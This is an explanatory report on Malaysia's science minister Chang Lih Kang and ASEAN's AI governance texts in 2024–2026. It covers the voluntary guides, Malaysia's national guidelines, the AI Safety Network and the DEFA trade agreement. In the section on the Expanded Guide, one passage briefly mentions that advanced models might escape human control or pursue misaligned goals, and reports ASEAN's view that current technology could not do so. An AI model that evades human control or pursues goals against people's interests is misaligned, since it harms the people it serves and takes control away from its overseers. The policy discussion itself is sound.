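# Chang Lih Kang on ASEAN coordination of AI governance during Malaysia's 2025 chairmanship

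## Chang's office and how ASEAN makes AI policy

Chang Lih Kang has been Malaysia's Minister of Science, Technology and Innovation since 3 December 2022, in the government of Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim. His ministry, MOSTI, led Malaysia's AI roadmap for 2021–2025 and issued the country's guidelines on AI governance and ethics in September 2024. Chang also represents Malaysia at one of the two regular meetings where ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) discuss AI. ASEAN, which Malaysia chaired in 2025, is a group of eleven countries that cooperate on areas including trade and security.

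That gives his opinions on regional AI rules some weight, but he does not negotiate those rules. ASEAN's AI guides came from its digital ministers, and Malaysia's representative in that group is Gobind Singh Deo, the Minister of Digital. It therefore matters whether a "Malaysian position" on AI in Southeast Asia comes from Chang or Gobind.

### Chang and MOSTI

Chang was born in Ipoh in 1980, trained as a civil engineer and later took a master's degree in public administration in Singapore. He won a seat in the Perak state assembly in 2008 and one in the federal parliament ten years later, and he is a vice-president of Anwar's People's Justice Party. He took on responsibility for AI when he became minister, and he inherited the AI roadmap that his ministry then carried out. The government timeline in AI Malaysia's *About NAIO* dates the roadmap to August 2022, a few months before his appointment.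 The OECD policy database's entry on it, *National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap (AI‑Rmap)* (2026), lists its concerns as governance, research, digital infrastructure, talent and AI adoption.

MOSTI works mostly through funding, research bodies and advice, none of which regulates what companies may sell. In *Advancing with AI at the fore*, the computer scientist Nurfadhlina Mohd Sharef describes a committee on blockchain and AI that the ministry set up to monitor the roadmap, and a "sandbox" programme that has supported 202 technology projects since 2020 with 115 million ringgit (nearly 26 million US dollars). Almost a fifth of those projects were in farming and forestry.

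In June 2024, Bernama, the national news agency, reported Chang's promise that the government would provide the infrastructure, policies and incentives to promote AI through his ministry, MOSTI. Two months later, in an interview for Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to boost AI adoption, fill talent gaps, says minister* (2024), he named two priorities, wider adoption of AI and a larger pool of people able to manage it. He hoped small and medium-sized firms would adopt the technology.

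### The Ministry of Digital and the National AI Office

The government created the Ministry of Digital alongside MOSTI on 12 December 2023, a year into Chang's term. Fabian Bigar, the new ministry's secretary general (its senior civil servant), said in *Charting Malaysia's Digital Future* in January 2025 that it brought together digital programmes from several agencies.

Responsibility for AI moved from MOSTI to the Ministry of Digital in stages. On 28 August 2024, two weeks after Chang's interview, the cabinet approved a National AI Office to coordinate AI policy and put it under the Ministry of Digital. MOSTI issued the national AI ethics guidelines about three weeks later, on 20 September. Anwar opened the new office on 12 December. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Launches National AI Office (NAIO)* (2024) lists the office's tasks as AI research, adoption and commercialisation, better policy frameworks,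 and attention to security and ethics. MyDIGITAL Corporation, an agency of the Ministry of Digital, guided the office through its first year.

The fullest account of how the two ministries shared the work is an article in *AI Governance and Innovation* by MOSTI's secretary general, Hasnol Zam Zam Hj. Ahmad (2026). It appeared online in August 2026, but he places the founding of the National AI Office in the previous year, so he evidently wrote it in 2025, the year of Malaysia's ASEAN chairmanship. He describes the office as the coordinator, with MOSTI building up research, talent and technical platforms, and the Ministry of Digital then rolling out infrastructure and putting digital services into use.

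Ahmad divides governance less clearly between the two ministries. He says both shape ethical standards and policy, and that MOSTI leads the national committee on international AI standards, which he groups with the guidelines as a "soft approach" that could sit beside legislation. Bigar, writing from the other ministry, lists AI governance and ethics among the National AI Office's initiatives, along with a national strategy for 2026–2030 to follow MOSTI's roadmap. He credits MOSTI with the old roadmap but gives it no role in the new strategy. Each official is describing his own ministry's responsibilities, which probably do overlap.

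Since then, responsibility for AI legislation has moved firmly to Gobind. The National AI Office opened a public consultation on an AI Governance Bill on 10 July 2026, as the law firm Baker McKenzie reported in *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026). On 28 July the office became a permanent government company, AI Malaysia Berhad, still under the Ministry of Digital. Its six functions include governance and international partnerships, and it houses a new AI safety institute. Gobind said in September that the bill, which his ministry is drafting, should reach parliament by the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). He also told parliament on 24 November that the bill would set up a system for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism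 for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

Chang has continued to speak about AI, but with a different emphasis. At a technologists' conference that August, he urged Malaysia to develop AI responsibly as well as adopt it, and talked about skills and data centres. He mentioned "agile governance" as one support for a high-tech economy (Xinhua, *Malaysia must go beyond mere AI adoption, develop technological solutions*, 2026).

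### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN dates from 1967, and ASEAN's Charter (2007) gave it a legal framework. Its members are Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Viet Nam. (Timor-Leste is the newest, and there were ten members when the digital ministers adopted the first regional AI guide in February 2024.)

The Charter makes consultation and consensus the basic principle of decision-making. In practice a proposal passes when no government objects strongly enough to stop it, so the drafters of a common text look for wording that every government can accept, whether it has strict rules at home or none. A declaration that all the members adopted is therefore good evidence of what they could jointly accept, but not of what Chang or Gobind would have written alone.

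ASEAN also has no legislature, and it cannot pass regulations that bind companies directly in every member state, as the European Union can. An annex to the ASEAN Charter lists the ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Assembly among "entities associated with ASEAN". Members sometimes sign binding agreements, but few of these concern AI and digital policy, and they bind governments first. Article 5 of the Charter requires members to take all necessary measures to carry out their obligations, including passing domestic laws. An ASEAN commitment would therefore normally apply to a company in Penang only if Malaysia passed a law to implement it.

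The ASEAN chair passes to another country each year. An ASEAN leaflet explaining the Charter lists a single chairmanship for the organisation's key high-level bodies among the Charter's main changes. The chair hosts the leaders' summits and proposes priorities. It can put a project it favours on the agenda and set a target date for leaders to approve it, but it cannot impose a rule on a member that objects. An achievement of "the Malaysian chairmanship" is therefore something that Malaysia proposed or advanced and every other member accepted.

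### The digital ministers and the science ministers

Below the summit, ministers meet by subject. Two of the ministerial bodies on the ASEAN Charter's list deal with AI. Both are on ASEAN's economic side, and each has its own committee of senior officials. The digital ministers' meeting (ADGMIN), the younger of the two, was added to the list in December 2019 and had met five times by June 2025. The science ministers' meeting (AMMSTI) had held its twenty-first session by then.

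The science ministers' remit is research policy. ASEAN's terms of reference for their meeting ask them to set the direction for science and technology, find money for programmes and help research reach the market. They do not mention regulating AI, but the ministers gave most of their attention to AI when they met at Siem Reap, Cambodia, on 7 June 2024. ASEAN's *AMMSTI Statement on AI* (2024), which they adopted there, shows how the work is divided. The ministers "noted" that a working group on AI governance now existed under the digital officials, and "welcomed" a programme under their own officials to build AI skills and capacity in the region in 2024 and 2025.

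That working group does most of the drafting. Senior digital officials set it up in March 2024 at a retreat in Phnom Penh, as recommended in the voluntary ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, published the month before. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) chairs it. According to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, the group writes regional frameworks, develops assessments for particular industries, runs joint studies and organises training. In January 2025 the digital ministers widened its mandate to include coordinating all of ASEAN's important AI initiatives.

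It is less clear how far that mandate reaches into the science ministers' work, because it came from the digital ministers and the science ministers have kept their own AI projects. At their 2026 meeting, the science ministers reviewed a Philippine-led project on AI in healthcare, as Viet Nam's Ministry of Science and Technology reported in *Promoting ASEAN cooperation in science, technology, and innovation*. The working group is clearly the main forum for rules, though, and Singapore has been frank about the advantage of running it. In *Singapore Concludes Fruitful Chairmanship of the ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2025), Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information told the country's public that Singapore's work in the group keeps "our businesses' and citizens' interests" well represented.

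Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025, but each ministerial meeting has its own chair. At the digital ministers' meeting in Thailand on 16 and 17 January 2025, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo handed the chair to Prasert Jantararuangtong, a Thai deputy prime minister. Laksana Tri Handoko of Indonesia's research agency chaired the science ministers' meeting in Jakarta that June (ASEAN, 2025).

| Meeting | Who represents Malaysia | Chair in 2024 | Chair in 2025 |
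|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' summit | Anwar Ibrahim | Laos | Malaysia |
| Digital ministers (ADGMIN) | Gobind Singh Deo | Singapore | Thailand |
| Science ministers (AMMSTI) | Chang Lih Kang | Cambodia | Indonesia |

During its 2025 chairmanship, Malaysia did not chair either of the ministerial meetings that handle AI, or the working group. Its leverage came from the summit, which Anwar chaired, and from whatever Gobind and Chang could persuade their counterparts to accept.

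### Voluntary guidance, interoperable rules and harmonised rules

Ministers who want countries to "align" on AI can mean different things by the word. In a hypothetical case, a firm sells the same essay-marking software to schools in Malaysia and Thailand.

Suppose first that both governments have only published *voluntary guidance*, which recommends testing such software for bias against pupils who write in a second language. The firm may run the test or skip it, and no authority will fine it either way. (A careful school might still ask for the results before buying, so guidance can have some effect without any law behind it.)

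Now suppose both countries have binding rules that differ. Both require the bias test, but Thailand also requires a teacher to review every failing mark. The rules are *interoperable* if compliance in one country counts towards compliance in the other. Thailand would then accept the Malaysian test report, and the firm would test once and add the teacher's review for its Thai customers. If Thailand insisted on a fresh test in a Thai laboratory, the firm would have to pay for a second test to show the same thing.

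*Harmonised* rules are the same, or nearly the same, in both countries. Malaysia and Thailand would both require the test and the review, so the firm could prepare one product and one set of documents. This is the simplest outcome for the firm, but it is the hardest for the governments because each would have to write the same requirements into its own law, and any of ASEAN's eleven governments can decline. Interoperable rules let each country keep its own law, but Thai officials have to trust a test they did not supervise, and somebody has to work out which Malaysian requirements match which Thai ones.

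ASEAN already does some of that matching for personal data. It has model contract clauses that companies can use when they send data across borders. MDDI described a joint guide linking these to the equivalent clauses of a network of Ibero-American data protection authorities, with a similar guide planned with China. A company that knows one set of clauses can use the guide to see where the two overlap and what it must change to satisfy the other. This is a modest form of interoperability, because the guide doesn't oblige a regulator to accept the other side's paperwork.

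IMDA describes the ASEAN Guide's aim for AI as regional alignment and interoperability between national frameworks, which is much less than a common law. Officials sometimes use such terms more loosely. Under their terms of reference, the science ministers are to "harmonize" cooperation between sectors, and Ahmad uses regulatory "harmonisation" to mean two Malaysian ministries bringing their policies into line. Neither use refers to eleven countries adopting the same rules for AI.

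## 2024: the ASEAN Guide and Malaysia's national AI guidelines

ASEAN and Malaysia each issued voluntary guidance on AI ethics in 2024. ASEAN's digital ministers adopted the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February, and MOSTI issued Malaysia's national guidelines in September. Each text has seven principles, and the two lists overlap heavily. Chang was responsible only for the Malaysian text, and Gobind, rather than Chang, linked it to ASEAN at its launch.

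### The ASEAN Guide

The Guide is for organisations that design, develop or use "traditional" AI, meaning systems that recommend, filter or predict. It covers commercial, non-military uses, but its wording is unclear on whether it includes "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications. The Guide has only a short section on the risks of generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound. These risks include deepfakes and convincing but false answers.

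The Guide is voluntary and does not change anyone's legal rights or duties. ASEAN calls it a "living document" that its bodies should review periodically.

The seven principles are transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. Human-centricity includes avoiding "dark patterns", which are designs, such as default settings that share people's data, that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. Under explainability, if even experts struggle to explain how a "black box" model works, the company can instead explain the effects of a decision or document that the system gives the same result for the same case every time.

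The ASEAN Guide puts its principles into practice through four components of governance. Internal governance means deciding who in the company is responsible for AI, perhaps through an ethics committee, though ASEAN accepts that this may be too much for a small firm. Human involvement concerns how much control a person should have over the system's decisions. Operations management covers the work from defining the problem and collecting data to testing the model and monitoring it in use. Communication includes telling customers that AI is involved and giving them a way to complain.

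An annex to the ASEAN Guide contains a risk assessment template with 39 questions, 23 of them about operations. One question is whether the training data represent the people the system will deal with, and ASEAN suggests checking the data against population statistics. The template has no scores or pass mark, and companies fill it in themselves.

ASEAN also recommends that national governments train workers, support AI start-ups, fund research, promote tools for AI governance and raise public awareness. These recommendations do not include passing an AI law. For the region, ASEAN recommends a working group, a collection of case studies and an adaptation of the Guide for generative AI. That adaptation became the Expanded Guide of January 2025.

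Singapore, which chaired the digital ministers that year, strongly influenced the Guide. The drafters adapted the template from one by Singapore's data protection commission. Three of the six case studies come from Singapore, and none comes from a Malaysian organisation. One describes how Singapore's government approves products built on large language models, which are generative AI and so fall outside the Guide's stated scope.

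### How the Guide would apply to credit scoring

The Guide comes closest to giving a rule where it deals with human involvement. A company estimates how severe the harm from its system could be and how probable that harm is, then chooses between three arrangements:

- *Human-in-the-loop*: the system makes a recommendation and a person decides.
- *Human-over-the-loop*: the system decides, but a person supervises it and can step in.
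- *Human-out-of-the-loop*: the system decides alone, and nobody can override it.

The ASEAN Guide mentions creditworthiness only briefly, as something companies already use AI to predict. But the method is easy to apply to a hypothetical Malaysian bank that uses a model to score home loan applicants.

Suppose that 700 people who would repay their loans apply each month, and the model wrongly marks 5% of them, or 35 households, as bad risks. A family that is refused can lose the house it wanted, because somebody else may buy it before another bank agrees to lend. ASEAN's list of factors includes people's livelihoods and whether the harm is reversible, so the severity here is high, and the probability is not negligible. The bank should keep a human in the loop, with a loan officer making each decision and using the score as one piece of evidence.

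For this to work, the officer has to understand what drove the score, or she won't know when to distrust it. ASEAN also warns of "rubber stamping". If the model is right nearly every time, she may get used to accepting its answer and miss the occasional error.

Suppose the bank also offers 150-ringgit instalment plans in a shopping app. A customer who is wrongly refused might be unable to buy a pair of shoes. If such errors are also rare, the risk is minimal and the model can decide alone, although the bank should still tell customers that it uses AI. A 15,000-ringgit motorcycle loan falls in between, so the bank might let the model decide while staff watch the results and step in if, say, refusals in one district suddenly double.

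The motorcycle loan example also shows a weakness in the method. ASEAN gives no figures for "high" or "low", and defines high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability. Taken literally, that covers every combination except low severity with low probability, leaving little room for a medium category. Two banks could therefore rate the same loan differently in good faith. The flexibility is deliberate, since ASEAN says the meaning of harm will vary by sector.

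Under the Guide, the bank should also avoid using ethnicity or gender to decide who gets a loan, but should use them afterwards to check whether the model treats some groups worse, because a postcode can act as a stand-in for ethnicity even when the bank has removed ethnicity from the data. The bank should also be able to explain a refusal. For example, it could tell the applicant, as one of ASEAN's sample explanations does, that a 15% lower average debt would have meant approval. If the model has refused someone a home loan by itself, ASEAN considers it reasonable to offer a review by a person.

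### The science ministers' statement of June 2024

Four months after the digital ministers adopted the Guide, the science ministers backed it in their Siem Reap statement of 7 June, where they "commend" it as a foundation for governing AI in the region. They gave much weaker support to a discussion paper on generative AI, which identified gaps in policy and law and recommended ways to fill them. They only "note" this paper, meaning that they acknowledge it without accepting its recommendations.

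The ministers' most concrete promise on governance was to work together on standards and protocols for data governance and protection, but they set no deadline. They also pledged to uphold transparency, fairness, inclusivity, accountability and respect for human dignity and rights. Much of the rest concerns research, training and infrastructure, including cooperation on language models that suit the region's own languages. The ministers cited a projection that AI could add 10 to 18% to ASEAN's economic output by 2030, or about a trillion US dollars.

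Chang travelled to Siem Reap for the meeting. Media Selangor's *Asean secretariat pledges full support for Malaysia’s chairmanship* (2024) reports that he spoke there on 6 June with ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, who praised Malaysia's commitment to start-ups in the region. He probably joined the ministers' session the next day, but the article does not cover it, and The Star's *Asean ministers meet in Cambodia to enhance cooperation in science, technology, innovation* (2024) describes those attending as ministers "or their representatives". Either way, the statement is collective and names no individual minister, so it does not show what Chang argued for.

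### Malaysia's national guidelines

MOSTI included seven principles in Malaysia's AI roadmap of August 2022, before ASEAN had its own seven. In 2024 it built a much longer document around them, *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics*, which has separate parts for end users of AI, for policymakers, and for developers, designers and suppliers.

The guidelines are voluntary for all three. MOSTI wants companies to apply them as self-governance alongside existing law, and expects individual industries to write more detailed versions. Like ASEAN, it plans regular updates. The guidelines discuss generative AI with examples, but leave policy on it, including intellectual property, to the next version.

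Building trust is one of the stated aims, and MOSTI had evidence that trust was low. In a survey of 800 people from government, industry and associations in the Klang Valley, around Kuala Lumpur, 84% disagreed that AI systems were secure. The survey took place in 2021 and 2022, mostly before the boom in generative AI.

The principles still needed work. MOSTI says it will develop operational definitions of them as the country adopts more AI. The copy on one Malaysian university's website still contains what look like reviewers' comments on the pages about the principles. According to one comment, the meaning of each principle varies from section to section, and each should be defined once.

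### How the two sets of principles compare

The two lists match closely by subject, though they divide it up differently.

| ASEAN Guide | National guidelines | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency | MOSTI includes the ability to challenge a decision; ASEAN puts this under communication |
| Fairness and equity | Fairness; inclusiveness | MOSTI makes inclusiveness a principle of its own |
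| Security and safety; robustness and reliability | Reliability, safety and control; privacy and security | MOSTI puts more stress on ultimate human control |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy and security | ASEAN also covers the quality of data |
| Accountability and integrity | Accountability | ASEAN holds deployers accountable; MOSTI names developers and owners of models |
| Human-centricity | Pursuit of human benefit and happiness | MOSTI puts human oversight here |

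Malaysia's list appeared in the roadmap 18 months before the ASEAN Guide came out, so Malaysia cannot have copied it from the Guide. The roadmap and the Guide both draw on the ethics texts of UNESCO and the European Commission, which probably explains the similarity. MOSTI describes the ASEAN Guide as a practical guide for the region, but leaves it out of the table that compares the national guidelines with seven documents from elsewhere, including ones from Japan, Britain and the United States.

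The differences over accountability could matter most to a company. Suppose the bank buys its credit model from a software firm. Under the ASEAN Guide, the bank is the "deployer" and should answer for the model's decisions. MOSTI's guidelines place responsibility on developers, model owners and "AI actors", and they count a bank that relies on AI to detect fraud as an end user. The bank could still be an "AI actor", so the two texts don't flatly contradict each other. But a lawyer drafting the bank's contract with the software firm would get different advice from each.

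The two documents also describe human oversight differently. The ASEAN guide allows a low-risk system to run with no human override, while MOSTI's list replaces that option with "human-in-command", in which a person oversees the whole system and decides when and how to use it. The 150-ringgit instalment plan could probably run automatically under either scheme, provided that somebody at the bank could switch it off.

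MOSTI also links its principles to the Federal Constitution and to the Rukun Negara, the national principles that Malaysia proclaimed in 1970, and it includes a section on responsible AI from an Islamic perspective. ASEAN, writing for ten countries, could not use such a national basis and only advises companies to take account of local norms and values.

### Chang's preface and the launch

In his one-page preface to the guidelines, Chang brings up international alignment once, when he writes that MOSTI and the trade ministry are taking part in work on AI standards at ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. He does not mention ASEAN. He hopes the guidelines will serve as a reference that builds trust, reduces ethical risk and speeds up the adoption of AI.

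His ministry goes further in the body of the document, where MOSTI lists "international harmonization" of regulation, certification and accreditation for AI products among its next steps. It says that aligning rules across borders would keep Malaysia's governance coherent "on a regional and global scale". Taken literally, harmonisation is more ambitious than the interoperability that ASEAN seeks, but MOSTI may be using the word loosely, since it also expects harmonisation to improve interoperability. The passage is the ministry's, and is weak evidence that Chang wanted identical AI rules across Southeast Asia.

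At the launch on 20 September, Chang spoke mainly about industry and the law. The Star's *AIGE to serve as initial reference for industries, AI players* (2024), a Bernama report, quotes him as wanting companies to treat the guidelines as "a discipline to adhere to" before the government introduced new laws. According to the report's paraphrase, he hoped parliament would enact parts of them, but expected this to take time. He considered existing laws adequate for the moment, but thought companies needed a common reference because AI was advancing quickly.

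MOSTI's appendix gives an idea of which existing laws he may have had in mind. It matches each principle with Malaysian statutes, such as the Consumer Protection Act 1999 for fairness and the Personal Data Protection Act 2010 for privacy. Fadillah Yusof, the deputy prime minister, was more insistent on new legislation. In his foreword he wrote that policymakers must pass laws to protect consumers, drawing on principles such as the right to an explanation and the right to collective redress. Chang did not rule such laws out, but he gave no date for them and did not specify which parts of the guidelines he wanted to see in law. (He returned to the question of legislation in May 2025.)

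At the same event, Gobind said that the national guidelines were in line with ASEAN's effort to coordinate AI frameworks across Southeast Asia, and that they would help Malaysia as chair in 2025. He also thought they could strengthen existing laws, including the Cyber Security Act, which had come into force less than a month before. Gobind was the natural person to talk about ASEAN because he represented Malaysia among the digital ministers, so Chang's silence on it in the report is weak evidence about Chang's own views.

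### The debate over voluntary guidance

Companies were free to ignore both texts. The best reason for a voluntary approach at regional level was that ASEAN members had such unequal AI capacity. In Fulcrum's *Beyond the Guide* (2024), Ngo Di Lan, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, pointed out that Singapore was clearly ahead while other members were at an early stage. A government with few AI specialists might have been unable to enforce a rule that Singapore could enforce straight away, and because ASEAN decides by consensus, that government could have blocked it. Voluntary guidance avoided this problem and left companies room to experiment. Ngo praised the Guide's risk-based approach for combining flexibility with protection against the worst risks.

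Ngo nonetheless doubted that the Guide would be enough. He wanted ASEAN to start discussing a binding treaty or code of conduct for high-risk AI, though he conceded that governments would find either far harder to agree on. His main example was autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Restricting such weapons is a reasonable cause, but it has little to do with the Guide, which does not cover military AI and came from ministers with no responsibility for defence.

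His argument is stronger for civilian uses, because his proposed treaty would also address biased algorithms and the use of advanced AI in critical decisions. If a bank's model unfairly denies a family a home loan, the family cannot sue the bank for ignoring the ASEAN Guide. The family would need a national law that covers the case, so how much help it got would depend on where it lived.

Governments can fix that lack of enforcement one country at a time. Ngo's other concern, that members needed to do more to harmonise their policies, is harder to fix this way because each new national law can add to the differences. Chang already expected Malaysia to put parts of its guidelines into law. Suppose Malaysia made software firms liable for faulty credit models, in keeping with MOSTI's principle of accountability, while Thailand followed the ASEAN Guide more closely and held only banks liable.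 A firm selling the same model in both countries would need different contracts and probably different insurance, although both governments could fairly claim to have followed the Guide's principle of accountability.

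## 2025 and 2026: ASEAN's generative AI guide, safety network and digital economy agreement

ASEAN followed the 2024 Guide with several more texts on AI over the next two years. The digital ministers approved a second voluntary guide, on generative AI, in Bangkok on 17 January 2025. That October, under Malaysia's chairmanship, the leaders adopted a declaration founding an AI safety network. In November 2026, under the Philippines' chairmanship, ministers signed a digital trade agreement that covers AI among many other subjects. Only the trade agreement is legally binding, and on AI it seems to provide for cooperation more than common rules.

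### The Expanded Guide

The 2024 Guide was mainly for companies. ASEAN wrote the Expanded Guide for policymakers, and its recommendations are for ASEAN as a whole. ASEAN deliberately left out recommendations to national policymakers but invites member states to apply the text voluntarily.

The six risks come from the short section on generative AI in the first Guide:

- mistakes, such as persuasive but wrong medical advice, and anthropomorphism, which means treating a chatbot as if it were a person
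- false answers and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation and fraud
- infringement of copyright and other intellectual property
- leaks of private or confidential information
- biases that a model picks up from its training data

ASEAN then makes recommendations in nine areas. Most involve writing guidelines, agreeing on definitions or sharing knowledge.

| Area | What ASEAN could do |
|---|---|
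| Accountability | Agree on how developers, cloud providers, deployers and users share responsibility |
| Data | Collect open datasets in the region's languages; coordinate personal data protection |
| Trusted development and deployment | Write safety guidelines; agree on what developers should tell the firms that use their models |
| Incident reporting | Agree on what an AI incident is and how to track one |
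| Testing and assurance | Develop regional benchmarks; list preferred testing tools |
| Security | Share methods of finding weaknesses; write guidelines on secure design |
| Content provenance | Share ways to mark AI-generated material, such as watermarks |
| Safety and alignment research | Connect researchers and national AI safety institutes |
| AI for public good | Collect examples of good use; educate the public |

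ASEAN has moved closer to MOSTI's guidelines on accountability. Under the 2024 Guide, a bank that buys a credit model is responsible for the model's decisions. Suppose the bank now licenses a chatbot that quotes a customer an interest rate the bank doesn't offer. The Expanded Guide treats responsibility for generative AI as shared by the developer, the cloud provider, the bank and the user. ASEAN borrows the idea from cloud computing, where provider and customer each have defined duties. The Expanded Guide does not settle who would compensate the customer, and suggests a forum that might produce voluntary principles.

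The recommendations on data address a problem many members share. Leading models were trained mostly on English text and perform less well in languages such as Thai and Vietnamese. Two of the four case studies describe attempts to fix this. The Vietnamese company VinAI trained its model PhoGPT on 102 billion words of Vietnamese, and Thailand's government is investing about 3 million US dollars in ThaiLLM. The other two cover a Singaporean testing toolkit and an internal programme at Accenture, the consulting firm. As in 2024, none comes from a Malaysian organisation.

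ASEAN also discusses "frontier" risks from highly advanced models. People might use such models to make biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks. The models might also escape human control or be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals that harm people. ASEAN reported a broad consensus that the technology of the time could not escape human control, and left these risks for "future consideration". That judgement is almost two years old, and AI develops quickly.

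ASEAN concedes that a reliable method for outside testers is still "a work in progress", and that the region needs enough independent organisations to do the testing. It proposes regional benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) that reflect local languages and cultures. These could help make countries' rules interoperable. In the earlier essay-marking example, Thai officials would find it easier to accept a Malaysian bias test if the two countries had already agreed on its contents. Singapore has a head start because Project Moonshot, the toolkit in the case study, comes from a foundation that IMDA set up.

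The proposals on safety and alignment research are modest. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Members would share findings, identify regional priorities and put their safety institutes in touch with one another, but ASEAN offers no money for the research itself.

### What the recommendation on incident reporting would involve

ASEAN wants its members to agree on what an AI incident is and how organisations should document and report one.

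Suppose a pharmacy chain uses the same chatbot in Penang and Bangkok. One evening the chatbot tells 60 parents to give their children twice the safe dose of a fever medicine. Pharmacists in Penang notice and warn all 40 parents there in time. In Bangkok, three of the 20 children end up in hospital.

Malaysian and Thai officials would first have to agree on whether both events count. The Expanded Guide refers them to the OECD's work, which distinguishes an AI incident, where harm has happened, from a hazard, where it plausibly could have. By these definitions, the Bangkok event was an incident and the Penang event was a hazard. If Malaysia recorded both incidents and hazards while Thailand recorded only incidents, Malaysia's chatbots would look more dangerous than Thailand's simply because Malaysia counted more types of event.

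The officials would then set levels of severity, since ASEAN wants the reporting burden to be proportionate. The chain might have to file a full report if three children were in hospital, and a short one for the near miss. The officials would also check for overlap with existing duties. If the chatbot had leaked the parents' names as well, the chain might already have to notify a data protection authority, and a second form with the same facts would waste its time.

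Each government would still have to decide who must report, how quickly, and what happens to a company that does not report. Malaysia may soon answer these questions through the reporting system planned in its AI Governance Bill.

### The Responsible AI Roadmap and the safety network

At the Bangkok meeting, the digital ministers also approved the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), says in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* that the roadmap, like the Expanded Guide, is meant to give member states practical tools for responsible AI. The safety network, ASEAN AI Safe, is supposed to help carry out the roadmap.

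The network was a project of Malaysia's Ministry of Digital. ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025) listed its aims as safety research, responsible adoption and "harmonised standards across ASEAN". Gobind announced in Bangkok that Malaysia would lead the network, and the digital ministers endorsed it at the same meeting. His ministry then carried out a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). Malaysia made the network one of its "priority economic deliverables", the projects it most wanted to complete as chair. MyDIGITAL's account mentions neither Chang nor MOSTI.

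On 12 August 2025 Malaysia hosted the first ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit in Kuala Lumpur, attended by digital ministers and public-sector officials (GovInsider, *Call for joint ASEAN effort to reap the benefits*). Kao told the summit that Malaysia was leading the drafting of the declaration on the ASEAN AI Safety Network. The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) reported that leaders would endorse the network in October, with a first rollout by early 2026.

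The leaders adopted the declaration on schedule, on 26 October. It makes the network voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and support national and regional safeguards. It will assist the senior digital officials and the working group that Singapore chairs, and it is open to cooperation with companies, academics, civil society and outside governments. CADE does not mention testing AI models, which is a large part of what national AI safety institutes do.

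The declaration left the digital ministers to settle the operating framework and funding, and Malaysia was to bring them a formal proposal. Malaysia wanted to host a permanent secretariat. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (December 2025) also described a governing council of senior officials that would set the network's direction.

Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists ten countries as implementing the declaration and omits Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN at the same summit. But Timor-Leste can presumably take part, since the declaration is in the name of ASEAN's member states.

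### Delays in opening the network

The business council expected the digital ministers to approve Malaysia's proposal in Hanoi in January 2026, and the headquarters to open soon afterwards. Gobind announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as The Star reported in *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). He said the ministers had endorsed the leaders' declaration. Their joint statement, adopted on 16 January, affirms the members' commitment to "operationalise" the network, but it records no approval of a detailed proposal or a budget (ASEAN, 2026). Pham Minh Chinh, then Viet Nam's prime minister, was also cautious at the meeting, calling for the network's "gradually effective operation", according to CAND's *Vietnam pledges continued active, responsible role in ASEAN digital cooperation*.

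By July the network still did not formally exist. Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, told an audience in Shanghai that it "will be formally established within this year". That was later than the planned early 2026 rollout, and it is unclear whether the network has opened since. Malaysia persuaded every other member to accept the idea within ten months, which was a diplomatic success for its year as chair. The network's effect on safety will depend on money, staff and a work programme, none of which the declaration provided.

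### DEFA and the Philippines' year as chair

The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) took much longer. Negotiations began in September 2023, continued through Malaysia's chairmanship and ended in Manila in late May 2026. Ministers signed the agreement there on 14 November, the day before the leaders' summit opened. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. handed the signed text to Kao at the opening ceremony, as Nuval reported in *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market* (2026).

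DEFA will enter into force 180 days after the signing, according to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026). That would be 13 May 2027. DEFA will replace ASEAN's 2019 agreement on electronic commerce, and its first projects will probably concern digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents.

Accounts differ on what DEFA requires on AI. Cepeda includes AI among the subjects of its "common rules", along with data flows, payments and cybersecurity. Kao, speaking before the signing, described its AI content as cooperation to prepare for regulatory frameworks. A government could satisfy a duty to cooperate by sending officials to an annual meeting, while a common rule might require Thailand to accept a Malaysian test report. Kao's description is more specific, so DEFA probably does not create anything like a regional AI law.

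Its other provisions could affect AI more directly. Easier data transfers would help companies that train models on data from several countries. DEFA also covers source code protection, as Abu Hassan reported in *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (2026). In other trade agreements, such clauses usually stop a government from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of sale, with some exceptions for regulators. Malaysian officials who wanted to inspect a foreign bank's credit model would need to know how broad DEFA's exceptions were.

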